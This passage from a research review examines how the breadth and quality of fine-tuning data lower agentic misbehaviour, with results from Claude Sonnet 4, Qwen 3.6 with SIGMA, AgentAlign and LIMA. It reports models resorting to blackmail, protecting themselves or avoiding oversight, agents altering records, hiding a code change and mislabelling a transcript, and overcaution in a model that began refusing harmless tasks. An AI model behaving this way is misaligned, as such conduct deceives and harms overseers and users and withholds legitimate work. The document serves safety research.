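The team then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

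| Added training data | Approximate tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the first dataset helped little, even though its roughly 10,000 examples closely resembled the test and the model behaved well in all of them. Training on better answers to the same kind of prompt helped much more. To get these answers, the team added instructions about ethics to the prompt while the model wrote, then removed those instructions before training.

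The advice data is the most surprising case because it closed a gap that Kutasov and colleagues attribute to missing agentic data, even though it contains only chats in which the user has to make the decision. The models may therefore have lacked practice in reasoning about conflicts between goals and rules more than practice with tools. Answer quality also mattered. Claude normally rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. When the team skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

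The model trained on the advice data also generalised better to other situations, with the best overall result for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with broader safety training.

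Another experiment varied only the form of the prompts. The team added tool descriptions to existing chat prompts for safety training and made the system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message) longer and more varied. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Mixing in these prompts made the model improve faster on the agentic dilemmas. The paper describes the effect as substantial in its introduction but as small, though significant, in its detailed results. Either way, varying the form of a prompt takes very little work.

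### Broad training without agentic examples

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) more strongly challenges the idea that agents need agentic safety data. After Qwen 3.6-27B was trained only on single-turn descriptions of dilemmas, its average misbehaviour rate in the Agentic Misalignment test fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.

The model produced its own training data from a written description of good behaviour. It first listed abstract choices, such as being honest about a mistake or hiding it, and set each in one of twelve domains, including medicine, business and creative writing. The choices covered three sources of danger: a user with bad intentions, misleading instructions in outside material such as web pages, and any tendency of the model to protect itself or avoid oversight. This produced 935 situations, and the model wrote up to eight pairs of prompts for each. The two prompts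 in a pair differ in one important fact, such as whether someone has authorized an action, so the right response differs too. For supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt with the description in its context, and the team kept the answer the model graded highest.

*SIGMA* compares the resulting dataset with two others. The first, STAR-1, is a small set of carefully chosen safety examples, with added harmless requests. The second is a baseline that uses the same twelve domains and three dangers but generates its prompts directly, without starting situations or matched pairs.

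| Training data | Approximate prompts | Misbehaviour in the agentic test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.1% |
| STAR-1 | 1,900 | 27.2% |
| Direct prompts from the same domains | 15,000 | 11.6% |
| *SIGMA*, one pair per situation | 1,800 | 9.8% |
| *SIGMA*, two pairs per situation | 3,600 | 1.1% |
| *SIGMA*, eight pairs per situation | 14,300 | 3.8% |

Dataset size cannot explain the advantage over STAR-1, because the smallest *SIGMA* set is about as large. Going from two pairs per situation to eight did not help. Two pairs already covered every situation, and the further pairs were variations on them. The baseline suggests that covering many domains and dangers accounts for much of the improvement, although the baseline also used answers written with the description of good behaviour in view. The STAR-1 answers came from a different model, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of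 prompt breadth.

The prompts posed a wide range of decisions. The team told the model to vary who knows what, who depends on the decision, and what pressure there is to do wrong, instead of only changing the wording. The artificial tasks suggest this variety matters, because new rules from the same narrow family did not help models generalize beyond it. Two of the three dangers, self-protection and avoiding oversight, are also what the agentic test is about, so the training data included the test's central choice, though not its format.

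The improvement was smaller on AgentHarm, where the score for carrying out harmful tasks fell from 22.6 to 14.8. AgentAlign training lowered Functionary-Small's score from 21.7 to 5.5. The comparison is rough because the models and graders differ, and Functionary also began refusing more harmless tasks. But it suggests that examples with tools may still be worth adding for that kind of misuse.

*SIGMA*'s improvement also depends on the model reasoning before it acts. With reasoning turned off, the *SIGMA* model misbehaved in 38.4% of the agentic scenarios, compared with 84.0% for the original model. The scenarios were also public before Qwen 3.6 came out, so the model could have read about them. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models that finished pretraining before the scenarios were published.

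### When a small addition is enough

*LIMA*'s 1,000 training examples contain no conversations with more than one turn. The trained model could still hold a coherent conversation, and *LIMA* reports that adding 30 handwritten dialogues greatly improved this ability. The pretraining data presumably contained a great deal of conversation, so the new examples only had to teach the model when to use an ability it already had.

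The same dataset included 13 example responses to harmful or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it had particular trouble when that intent was implicit. The project did not train a model without the 13 examples, so their effect is unknown, but they clearly weren't enough. Recognizing a disguised request requires judgement in many different situations, while taking turns in a conversation works much the same way whatever the subject.

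Some gaps concern facts a model could not have learned in pretraining, such as its own name. Ivison and colleagues wrote 140 examples to teach Tülu 2 who it was and who had made it. They also removed examples that mentioned other AI systems, because those might have taught it the wrong answer.

Checking whether a model already behaves well when the prompt tells it to can help predict whether a gap will be easy to close. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3.6 both wrote good answers to dilemmas when the prompt included written principles. Their developers could therefore fine-tune them on their own answers, which made that behaviour the default. Ministral hardly refused anything even when told to, so *AgentAlign* needed example refusals from another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

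Changing the weights less may protect an ability that fine-tuning would otherwise damage. Training only a small set of added weights preserved nearly all of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's TydiQA score, but its AlpacaEval score was 78.6 instead of 86.6. Adding some multilingual data might have avoided this trade-off.

### Finding gaps before release

Developers can catch some gaps by comparing scores on each task before and after every stage of training, as the Tülu 2 results show, but only for tasks they already test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that many safety tests consist of questions about what a model would do in a short written scenario, which resemble the prompts used in safety training. A model can do well on both and still behave badly as an agent.

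Changing one feature of a test prompt can expose a gap in coverage without a new benchmark. Changing the AI's name affected Claude's behaviour, and rewording a request often changed a reward model's ranking. Neither change should matter, so a large effect suggests that the training data tied the right behaviour to particular kinds of prompt.

Finding new kinds of failure requires a broader search. Anthropic simulated workplaces where an agent's mistake could do harm, and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Once developers have a concrete example, they can build a test for similar failures and look for the cause.

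Kutasov and colleagues describe how researchers at Anthropic propose a cause for a problem and test it, for example by training with and without the suspected data. The researchers then try repairs, measure them on a test that differs from the new training data, and apply the best ones to a full training run. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and the assessment revealed a weakness to harmful system prompts.

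Even thorough agentic tests miss some gaps. Other companies can build software around a model with different tools and memory, and the model's developer cannot try every combination. Tests also become less informative once developers train on similar prompts, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail test.
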